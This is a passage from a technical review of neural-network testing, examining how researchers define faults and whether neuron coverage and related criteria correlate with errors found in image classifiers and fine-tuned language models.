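The tools in the previous section found thousands of failures, but a failure is one input on which the output is wrong. A fault is the underlying defect, and a single fault can cause any number of failures. In an ordinary program, a tester can usually trace a failure to its fault. If a program reads one item past the end of a list, a fuzzer may find a thousand files that crash it, all because of the same line. Correcting that line stops all the crashes.

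When a neural network misclassifies a picture, the error can't be traced to a line of code. The code that does the arithmetic is correct, and the wrong answer depends on thousands or millions of weights at once. The usual repair is to retrain the network with more or better data, which changes many of the weights and can introduce new errors while correcting old ones. Researchers have to define a fault before they can count faults in a network, and their definitions differ widely.

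### How one digit becomes 785 failures

Counting failures would avoid the problem, but the count is easy to inflate, as Pei and colleagues warned. If a network classifies a handwritten 7 from MNIST as a 1, a tester can change one of the image's 784 pixels by a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. Nobody could see the difference, and the network will almost certainly still output 1. Doing this to each pixel in turn gives 784 new images, so the tester has about 785 failures. Changing two pixels at a time gives another 306,936 images.

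Suppose a second tester finds ten digits that the network gets wrong, each for a different reason. The first tester found 78 times as many failures, but learned about only one badly handled 7. For this reason, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, reject misprediction rates as a yardstick. They point out that testers of ordinary software try to find as many distinct faults as possible, rather than as many failures as possible.

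### Adversarial examples and disagreements

According to Kim and colleagues, critics of Neural Coverage, most studies of coverage for neural networks use adversarial examples as their faults. These are convenient because attack software can produce them in bulk, and the tester already knows the right label from the original image. But when an attack succeeds on most images, the number of faults found mostly reflects how many images the tester attacked.

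This definition excludes a sloppily written 7 that the network gets wrong without any tampering. Kim and colleagues think such ordinary but tricky inputs matter at least as much as tampered ones for judging whether the network does its job. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, likewise consider pixel-level tampering more relevant to security, since a working camera would rarely record such changes.

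DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks as its oracle, so it misses every error that the networks share, and there may be many. Suppose three networks each misclassify 5% of pictures. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only one picture in 8,000. But networks for the same task often learn from the same data, and if it contains no snow-covered stop signs, all three may mistake one for a speed limit sign. In the worst case, they give the same wrong answers on the same 5% of pictures, and the tester finds none of their errors. The number of faults found also depends on which networks are compared, because nearly identical networks rarely disagree, however many errors each makes.

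### Clusters of similar errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to get closer to causes by grouping errors that look alike. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect every image it gets wrong.
2. Pass these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on photographs, and record 512 numbers that describe each image's visual features.
3. Add two more numbers, one for the correct class and one for the class the network chose.
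4. Compress the 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, because groups are hard to find when the points are spread thinly over so many.
5. Run a clustering algorithm that treats each dense region as a group and discards isolated points as noise.

Each cluster then counts as one fault. A thousand near-copies of one 7 would probably end up in the same cluster and count once.

| Data and network | Errors on training images | Errors on test images | Clusters |
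|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 |
| Digits, LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 137 |
| Clothes, LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 147 |

The digit networks are unusually weak. This LeNet-5 classifies 88% of the test digits correctly, while other researchers' versions reach about 99%. A well-trained network would therefore produce far fewer errors to cluster.

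To check that a cluster has a common cause, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, and tested them on the other 15%. They did this five times for each of the ten largest clusters. Before retraining, accuracy on these images was zero by definition. Afterwards it averaged 67% for the 12-layer network and 69% for ResNet-20, compared with 28% and 30% on the other clusters.

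A shared cause isn't the only possible explanation for this large difference, because training on some images usually helps with similar images, whatever made the network fail on them. The improvement on other clusters also hardly varied with the cluster used for retraining (27% to 29% for the 12-layer network). This suggests that much of this improvement came from retraining itself, and a control that retrained on the original data alone would have shown how much.

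Clustering can also split errors with one cause into many clusters. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) may scatter errors over every class and produce dozens of clusters. The algorithm also discards rare errors as noise. It dropped 213 of the 3,009 misclassified house numbers, although an isolated error can be as dangerous as a common one. The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues present the clusters as an approximation.

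### Mistakes in training, and mutants that imitate them

The closest equivalent to a faulty line of code is a mistake that a developer made while building or training the network. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) catalogues such mistakes, based on 1,059 code changes, bug reports and discussions from GitHub and Stack Overflow and on interviews with 20 researchers and developers. Its five main categories are the network's structure, the format of its data, training, the use of graphics processors, and the use of programming libraries. Of the 15 kinds of fault listed in a survey of 21 other developers, 13 had each been encountered by at least half of them.

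Many of these faults cause no crash. One developer loaded data with its channels in the wrong order, and the program ran anyway. Another said that a learning rate off by a factor of 10 or 100 could change accuracy by 10% to 15%. Interviewees also raised problems that rarely or never appeared in the online sources, such as wrong labels and too little training data, probably because posting a question on a forum can't solve them.

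Real faults are hard to collect in quantity, so researchers also plant faults by making altered versions of a network, called mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if the original network answers correctly and the mutant doesn't. *DeepMutation* (2018) introduced mutants made by altering the training data, the training program or the finished network, but left open how well these match human mistakes. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) based its mutations on real faults. Its 24 kinds of mutation include wrong labels, missing training data, a lower learning rate and a removed activation function. The tool looks for mutants that tests can kill, but not too easily.

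Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested whether mutants behave like real faults. They gathered 86 real faults with known fixes. For each fault, they trained the faulty network, the fixed network and DeepCrime's mutants of the fixed network five times each, because training is partly random. For each test image, they recorded the share of the five runs in which the fixed network was right and the faulty network or mutant was wrong.

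| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Real fault | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Larger of the two | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Coupling strength is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's sum, here 1.0/1.4, or 0.71. It estimates how far tests that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, here 1.0/2.4, or 0.42. It also falls when the real fault causes errors that the mutant doesn't.

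Most types of DeepCrime mutation had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but median overlap was only 0.15 to 0.25. This gap suggests that real faults usually cause errors on many more images than the mutants do. Mutants made by altering a finished network, such as by adding noise to its weights, scored lower on both measures, though they take much less computation because they need no retraining. Part of the mismatch may arise because each DeepCrime mutant contains one change, while real faults often combine several.

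Even a perfect imitation would cover only errors caused by a developer's mistake. A network trained on good data with sensible settings still gets some digits wrong. Each wrong answer is a failure, but by this definition the network has no fault.

### Whether the input makes sense

All of these definitions require inputs on which a wrong answer is evidence of a fault. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will label even a car as an animal. That mistake is weak evidence of how well the network recognizes animals. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the set the network is meant to handle. A valid input can still cause a false alarm if altering it has changed its correct label. If a tool alters a 5 until it looks like a 6 and the network outputs 6, the tool records a failure although the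 network is right.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, automated judging whether a test is valid. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on the same data as the network under test. Because it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, they counted a test as invalid if its reconstruction quality fell below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that best separated digits from pictures of clothes, and house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from DeepXplore and two other tools were invalid, and for one tool, DeepConcolic, all of them were.

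Adding the invalid tests to the valid ones also raised neuron coverage, from 69% to 81% in one DeepXplore run on LeNet-1. Across eight networks, three tools and four coverage criteria, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. That figure is inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. Without DeepConcolic, the share is 59%.

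Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 assessors online to judge whether images were valid. They showed each image to two assessors and set aside those on which the two disagreed. The images came from five tools, each starting from a single class (the digit 5 for handwriting and house numbers, pizza for photographs). The table compares the judgements of Dola and colleagues' autoencoder with those of the assessors.

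| Tool | Digits: valid, autoencoder | Digits: valid, people | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid, people | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 90% | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that still showed the original digit. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, which often turns the black background of a digit grey. The autoencoder had not been trained on grey backgrounds and rejected most of these images, but people could still read them. The 42% figure therefore probably overstates how many tests were meaningless. But the autoencoder accepted all of Sinvad's altered pizza photographs, while people accepted only 60% of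 those on which they agreed.

A test image can be valid without revealing a fault, as Sinvad's results on house numbers show. Sinvad changes the compact code from which a generative network produces an image, so its images look realistic, and people accepted 90% of them as valid. But only 9% of the accepted images still showed the original digit, a 5, and the rest were false alarms.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same approach with 364 assessors to compare three kinds of image generator. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two step sizes, the search produced an apparent failure from every usable starting image for all three generators. A generative adversarial network produced 69 apparent failures, of which people judged 22 valid and 5 both valid and still in the original class. A diffusion model,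 which builds images by removing noise step by step, produced 87, of which 54 were valid and 37 also kept their class. The human check therefore reduced the success rate from 100% to 7% for the adversarial network and to 43% for the diffusion model.

### How the definition can reverse a correlation

Suppose a researcher measures three test suites, the first of which consists of the near-copies of one 7. The numbers are invented.

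| Suite | Neuron coverage | Failures | Clusters of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one digit | 40% | 785 | 1 |
| Digits in one person's handwriting | 50% | 60 | 6 |
| Digits in many people's handwriting | 60% | 30 | 12 |

Higher coverage goes with fewer failures but with more clusters, so the same suites can support opposite conclusions about coverage.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues got a similar result when they studied the diversity of the images instead of neuron coverage. In preliminary experiments, diversity did not correlate significantly with the misprediction rate. When they counted clusters of similar errors instead, one of their diversity measures did correlate with the number of faults. A study that reports more faults at higher coverage may have counted altered images, groups of similar errors or killed mutants, and its result applies only to what it counted.

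## Whether higher neuron coverage goes with more faults found

Researchers measure the neuron coverage of many test suites, count the faults each one finds, and check whether suites with higher coverage find more. Most independent studies since 2019 have found a weak link or none. Earlier papers reported more encouraging results, but these were probably due in part to the size of the test suites or to the changes the researchers had made to the inputs.

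### How a correlation can arise by accident

Suppose a network has 100 neurons. Fifty of them activate on nearly every picture, and each of the other 50 activates on only one picture in 500. The network gets 2% of pictures wrong, and its errors are unrelated to the rarely active neurons. A tester picks two test suites at random.

| Pictures in the suite | Expected neuron coverage | Expected failures |
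|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 20 |

The larger suite has higher coverage and finds more failures, but only because it contains more pictures. Anything else that grows with the number of tests, such as running time, would also correlate with the number of failures found. A fair comparison therefore needs suites of equal size.

In a common experiment, researchers measure the coverage of an ordinary test set, add adversarial examples, and measure again. But changing an input changes the activations it produces, so some neurons may pass the threshold for the first time even if the network's answer stays the same. The numbers below are also invented.

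| Suite | Failures | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pictures | 0 | 60% |
| Originals plus 1,000 altered copies that the network gets wrong | 1,000 | 70% |
| Originals plus 1,000 altered copies that the network gets right | 0 | 69.5% |

The third row shows that harmless changes account for 9.5 points of the 10-point increase. With only the first two rows, a researcher would attribute the whole increase to the failures. Ma and colleagues had no comparison like the third row when they added adversarial images to the ordinary test set in their DeepGauge experiments.

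### Building coverage into an attack

In 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues warned in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that criteria modelled on code coverage can mislead testers. The same year, Dong, Zhang and colleagues published *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, whose title states its main finding. Robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes the input slightly.

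Aghababaeyan and colleagues write that in this early work, coverage rose with the number of misclassified inputs when the test suites contained adversarial examples, but there was no significant correlation when the suites contained only natural images. One would expect this if altering the inputs had raised coverage.

A much larger experiment followed from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two adversarial attacks so that the attacks would raise coverage on purpose. One of these, CW, looks for a small change to an image that makes the network's answer wrong. With their addition, the attack tries to make this sum as small as possible:

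α × (how strongly the network still favours the right answer) + (largest change to any pixel) + λ × (unevenness of the activations)

The last term, which is new, compares the activations in the chosen layers with an even distribution, so it is large when a few neurons are very active and the rest are nearly inactive. The attack can reduce it by activating more neurons. The weight λ ranged from 0, which gives the ordinary attack, to 100,000. Harel-Canada and colleagues added the same term to PGD (projected gradient descent), which increases the network's error in small steps while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

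They generated 2,095 suites for eight networks: four that read digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. Every suite had 100 images, so suite size could not affect the result. They counted an image as a failure if the attack succeeded on it. The steering networks output an angle instead of a class, so they divided the angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and treated each as a class.

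The researchers then correlated coverage with the share of failures for each network, attack and coverage threshold. They did the same for how natural the test suite's images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. This gave 64 correlations for each of the three measures, and they counted a correlation as strong only if it was at least 0.7.

| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
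|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 is demanding. On ResNet-56, one of the photograph networks, the correlation between coverage and failures was between 0.52 and 0.59 in five of the eight settings, and none of these counted as support. But the results were also erratic. With the CW attack on one of the digit networks, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. A tester could hardly rely on a measure whose relationship with failures reverses after such a small change in the threshold.

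The experiment's design also favours negative correlations. The attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images with λ at 0, 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000, probably because they were being optimized for two goals at once. DeepXplore's coverage term had similarly reduced the number of disagreements. The experiment is therefore good evidence against making coverage a goal of an attack, but weaker evidence about test suites built without aiming for coverage.

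Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of two suites with 29% and 33% coverage. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the second suite was about 30 times as far from the originals as the first.

The answers became less varied because raising coverage pushed the network towards answering 8. In a separate test, the researchers took 300 digits that a network read correctly, 30 of each kind, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40% in relative terms, to 34%, but the network then read 45% of the images as an 8. Ordinary 8s tend to activate more neurons than other digits do, so making an image look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage. Failures in which the network wrongly answers 8 may well share a cause, so many of them may reveal few distinct faults.

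Harel-Canada and colleagues also generated suites with DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and failures for either tool. Many of the driving images had turned completely white but kept their original labels. A white image doesn't show where the car should go, so a wrong answer on one isn't evidence of a fault.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

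Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) asked a more practical question in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*: does a network get better when its developers retrain it on tests that raise coverage? Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and extended it to a fourth dataset, a collection of satellite images. It works as follows:

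1. Split the training data into several parts, and alter the images in the first part with DeepHunter's random transformations, such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness.
2. Keep each altered image that the network misclassifies and that also raises coverage.
3. Add these images to the training set.
4. Repeat with the next part, so that each new training set contains the previous one and has at least the same coverage.
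5. Retrain the original network on each of the training sets, and measure the quality of the results.

Yang and colleagues used 11 measures of quality, all based on adversarial examples. The measures include the share of these examples that fool the network and the network's confidence in its wrong answers. Like Yan and colleagues, they found that none of the measures improved steadily as coverage rose.

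Each training set in this experiment is also larger than the last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of more data. Yang and colleagues therefore added a more direct test, retraining some networks on altered images that raised coverage and others on altered images that did not. Every image in both groups had caused a failure, so the test avoids the problem in the invented example above, where only one set of altered pictures caused failures.

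The two groups of networks did not differ significantly on any of the 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if coverage had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. A small experiment can miss a real effect, so these results do not prove that coverage is useless for retraining. Yang and colleagues don't mention giving both groups the same number of images.

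### Coverage-guided mutation against gradient attacks

Yan and colleagues had also found that PGD exposes more failures than DeepHunter. Yang and colleagues confirmed this and added a cheaper attack, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which changes the image in a single step:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the network's error)

One attack brightens or darkens every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. PGD repeats this step several times. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the images from these two attacks than of those from DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

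This result is unsurprising because a gradient attack increases the error directly, whereas DeepHunter applies random transformations and keeps the results that raise coverage. The comparison also counts failures rather than distinct faults.

DeepHunter seems to find errors that gradient attacks miss. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on images from gradient attacks, accuracy on DeepHunter's tests fell (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's tests did not fix the errors that gradient attacks exposed. Both kinds of retraining also made the networks less accurate on ordinary images.

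Yan and colleagues suggested, plausibly, that the mismatch arose because DeepHunter can rotate and blur an image and the gradient attacks cannot. To test this, Yang and colleagues built one version of DeepHunter that could only change pixel values, for instance by adding noise, and another that could only use transformations such as rotation and blur. If Yan and colleagues were right, retraining with gradient attacks should have protected better against the version that changes pixel values, but it did not.

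This favours DeepHunter, but coverage may not be the reason, since Yang and colleagues did not test a version that saved altered images at random.

### Natural images and clusters of errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoided altered inputs by drawing random suites from ordinary test images. They drew 60 suites of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each suite only with others of the same size. They counted each cluster of similar errors as one fault.

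They measured the link with Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by faults found. With 60 suites, values between about −0.25 and 0.25 are not statistically significant. The table shows the lowest and highest correlation across the five suite sizes for each of four networks. Geometric diversity, in the last column, measures how varied the images are.

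| Network | Neuron coverage | Boundary coverage | Top-k coverage | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.22 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| LeNet-1, digits | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.30 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| LeNet-4, clothes | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

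Only two of the 20 correlations for neuron coverage were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Boundary coverage was even less reliable. On LeNet-1, its correlation with faults was −0.30 for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200, both significant.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues' conclusion that there is no correlation between coverage and faults is slightly too strong. For neuron coverage, 16 of the 20 correlations were positive, and the average of all 20 was about 0.09. For top-k coverage, all 20 were positive, with an average of 0.17. These numbers are consistent with a real but very weak link, which would be of little use to someone choosing between two test suites.

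Geometric diversity did better, with an average of 0.31. It starts from the visual features that VGG-16 records for each image, as the clustering of errors did. If V is a table of these features with one row per image, then:

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

Here Vᵀ is the table V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. For two images, the score is the squared area of the parallelogram that their features span. Images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square and score 1, while images with the nearly identical features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) score 0.01. The calculation doesn't run the network under test, so a tester doesn't need access to its neurons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that it also takes much less time than the coverage criteria.

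But a correlation of 0.31 is modest, and part of it may come from the method. Because the diversity score and the clusters use the same kind of features, a suite with more varied features might reach more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this by clustering the whole test set, including the images the network gets right. They found no significant positive correlation between the number of these general clusters in a suite and the number of fault clusters. This makes the worry less serious, although the two measures still share their features.

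In small suites, the number of clusters found may also be close to the number of failures. LeNet-5 gets about 12 digits in 100 wrong. If its 85 clusters were equally large, those 12 errors would fall into about 11 of them. The distinction matters more in suites of 1,000 images, which have about 120 errors.

### Language models: adversarial text and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues ran the most direct test of the altered-input problem, using three kinds of transformer-based language models. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole text at once and are often used to classify it, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 produce text one token at a time, and models such as T5 combine an encoder with a decoder. The tasks included classifying news stories, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and translating and summarizing text.

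For the classification tasks, they started from 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They then made two sets of altered copies:

- **Adversarial texts**, in which changes to letters or words make the model's answer wrong.
- **Noise texts**, in which similar changes leave the answer as it was.

In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question doesn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes it wrong. Each set of copies is as large as the original set, so comparing the two sets of copies controls for suite size and for the effect of altering the texts at all.

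At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so adding adversarial texts could not increase coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, the original texts covered 83%, which left some room for an increase.

The next table shows how many percentage points each set of altered texts added to the coverage of the originals. Its last row is for causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion defined as the share of connections between neurons that a statistical test can detect from the activations alone.

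| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: adversarial | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: adversarial | Encoder–decoder: noise | Encoder–decoder: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
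| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Adversarial inputs raise boundary and strong activation coverage by about 20 points, but harmless noise raises them almost as much, so these increases don't show that either metric is good at detecting errors.

Ren and colleagues give the average coverage advantage of adversarial texts over noise as both 0.32 and 0.28 percentage points, and the entries in their full table average about 0.23. The discrepancy hardly matters, because harmless changes reproduce about 95% of the coverage increase from adversarial texts. Over all the criteria and settings in that table, noise added 4.6 points on average and adversarial texts added 4.8.

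Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples, and the remaining advantage was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 cases where coverage still had room to rise. The clearest exception to the general pattern is neuron coverage on decoder-only models, where adversarial texts added more than twice as much as noise did. Still, a tester usually has one suite and one coverage figure, and a two-point difference is too small to show whether the suite contains errors. Ren and colleagues don't report how many letters or words each kind of alteration changed. If the adversarial texts differed more from the originals, that could explain some of the gap.

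### Guided generation of text

Even if coverage is a poor sign of errors in a finished test suite, it could still help a fuzzer find them. Ren and colleagues tested this by mutating 1,000 seed texts: they replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. The coverage-guided versions of the fuzzer put a mutated text back in the queue if it raised coverage. The table shows how many of 10,000 mutated texts changed the model's answer in the classification tasks.

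| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| All three together | 2,045 | 20.45% |

Combining all three criteria raised the share by 4.56 percentage points, which is 29% more errors than random mutation found. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match any figure in the table.) Neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors, and two runs of random mutation could easily differ by 50 errors.

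For translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues measured the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text. Mutation guided by all three criteria lowered BLEU by 10.7%, compared with 7.1% for random mutation.

These gains are larger than anything in the comparison with noise. But the test may be unfair to random mutation, as TensorFuzz's may have been, because only the guided versions could mutate a saved text again. The version with all three criteria saved a text whenever coverage rose on any of them, so it had the most chances to build on earlier changes.

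Measuring coverage also takes time. With all three criteria, the classification run took about 265 seconds and the run for translation and summarization took more than two hours. The time spent measuring coverage could have gone to testing more randomly mutated texts.

The models in this study date from 2018 to 2023. Results were similar from BERT, with 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), up to the largest model, Llama-2, with 7 billion. This gives some reason to expect similar results from somewhat larger models. But the inputs were at most 256 tokens long, and the researchers had fine-tuned the models for specific tasks, so the experiments provide little information about a general-purpose assistant that works through long documents.

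### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Neuron coverage did better when Ren and colleagues tested whether it reflects the variety of a test suite. In one experiment, they compared texts from a single class with texts from two classes. They measured the following neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75:

| Suite | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 texts from one class | 59.0% | 67.1% | 33.9% |
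| 5,000 texts from one class | 67.5% | 67.3% | 34.7% |
| 2,500 texts from each of two classes | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |

The last two suites are the same size, so the difference between them comes from the second class. For T5 and Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class barely raised coverage, while including a second class raised it by about three points. Across all criteria and models, the three suites ranked in the expected order by coverage in 30 of 33 cases.

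Coverage also did fairly well when Ren and colleagues ranked their original texts against a larger and a smaller set of altered copies. The criteria produced the expected order in 44 of 55 cases, or 40 of 45 without the two versions of Neural Coverage. Neuron coverage produced it for every model and task type at a threshold of 0.75, but often failed to at 0.25, where coverage was saturated and differed little between the suites. The critics of Neural Coverage dispute this way of ranking suites, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for classes.

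Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that coverage does not correlate with diversity, which seems to contradict this. Their result probably differs from that of Ren and colleagues because the two studies compared different kinds of suites. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used random samples of the same size from one test set, which are all about equally varied, so they were testing whether coverage tracks small differences in diversity. Ren and colleagues built suites whose diversity differed greatly, for example by leaving out a whole class.

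Coverage might therefore reveal that a test suite lacks an entire kind of input, if the threshold is high enough to avoid saturation. This is useful only if the tester doesn't already know. A tester with labelled data can count the examples in each class, and geometric diversity is an alternative that doesn't require running the network under test.

### Results in favour of newer criteria

Researchers who propose a new criterion usually report that it finds faults. In the clearest example, Yuan and colleagues accept that earlier criteria correlate poorly with the quality of a test suite, but describe their own, Neural Coverage, as substantially correlated with both a suite's diversity and its ability to reveal errors.

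Part of their evidence is that suites of adversarial examples score higher than ordinary test sets, but altered inputs can distort this kind of comparison. When Ren and colleagues controlled for this on language models, neither version of Neural Coverage was significantly higher for adversarial texts than for noise in any of the three kinds of model.

Causality-aware coverage did better in the same experiments. Adversarial texts increased it significantly more than noise did in all three kinds of model, with p-values between 0.003 and 0.008. For decoder-only models, adversarial texts added about six times as much coverage as noise. But the increases were small, at most one percentage point, and the 5,000 original texts together covered less than 3% of the connections in each model.

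Lei Ma, who led the work on DeepGauge, co-wrote Ren's study, so its negative results on boundary and strong activation coverage come partly from someone who helped create those criteria. Ren and colleagues call current criteria "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors, but accept that they can assess simple kinds of diversity.

The best evidence that a coverage measure can help find errors is still the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which fuzzing guided by Neural Coverage found nearly twice as many errors as random mutation. Both methods produced the same number of images, so suite size cannot explain the difference. But the guided fuzzer could try more mutations for each image it kept. A comparison that gave both methods the same number of network runs, and let random mutation build on its own earlier changes, would show how much of the difference comes from the coverage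 measure.

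## The argument from code coverage to neuron coverage, premise by premise

The case for neuron coverage rests on an analogy. Pei and colleagues compare a neuron to a statement in a program, because each transforms the output of earlier ones and passes the result on. A test suite that never runs a statement will miss any bug in it, so they expect a suite that leaves neurons inactive to miss errors too. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

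1. In programs, tests that cover more code expose more bugs.
2. A neuron is a meaningful part of a network, as a branch is of a program.
3. Passing the threshold is to a neuron what running is to a line of code.
4. A faulty part causes a visible failure once a test exercises it.
5. Covering something new brings a fuzzer closer to failures it could not reach before.

If all five premises were true, test suites with higher neuron coverage should find more faults, and a fuzzer guided by coverage should find them faster. Most experiments on networks have found only weak signs of either, and the premises help explain why. If a premise is false, neuron coverage might still work for some other reason, but there is one less reason to expect it to.

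### Premise 1: more code coverage, more bugs

Part of this premise is hard to dispute, because a test can't trigger a bug in code it never runs. It is much less clear whether a test suite's coverage predicts how many bugs the suite will find.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From the tests that each program's developers had written, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough), for a total of 31,000 suites. They then used a tool to make thousands of mutants, or faulty copies, of each program, for instance by negating a condition, and counted how many mutants each suite detected.

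The table shows Kendall's correlation between statement coverage and the number of mutants detected, with suites of all sizes mixed together. Kendall's correlation compares suites two at a time, so a value of 0.94 means that the suite with more coverage also detected more mutants in about 97% of pairs.

| Program | Share of all mutants detected | Share detected of those in code the suite ran |
|---|---|---|
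| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These correlations are mostly high, but larger suites both have more coverage and detect more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, the correlation dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with all mutants detected fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage, because the three kinds they measured ranked the suites in nearly the same order.

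Two weaknesses of the study might matter here. It treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as harmless, which removed up to 35% of the mutants in a program. The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found a link.

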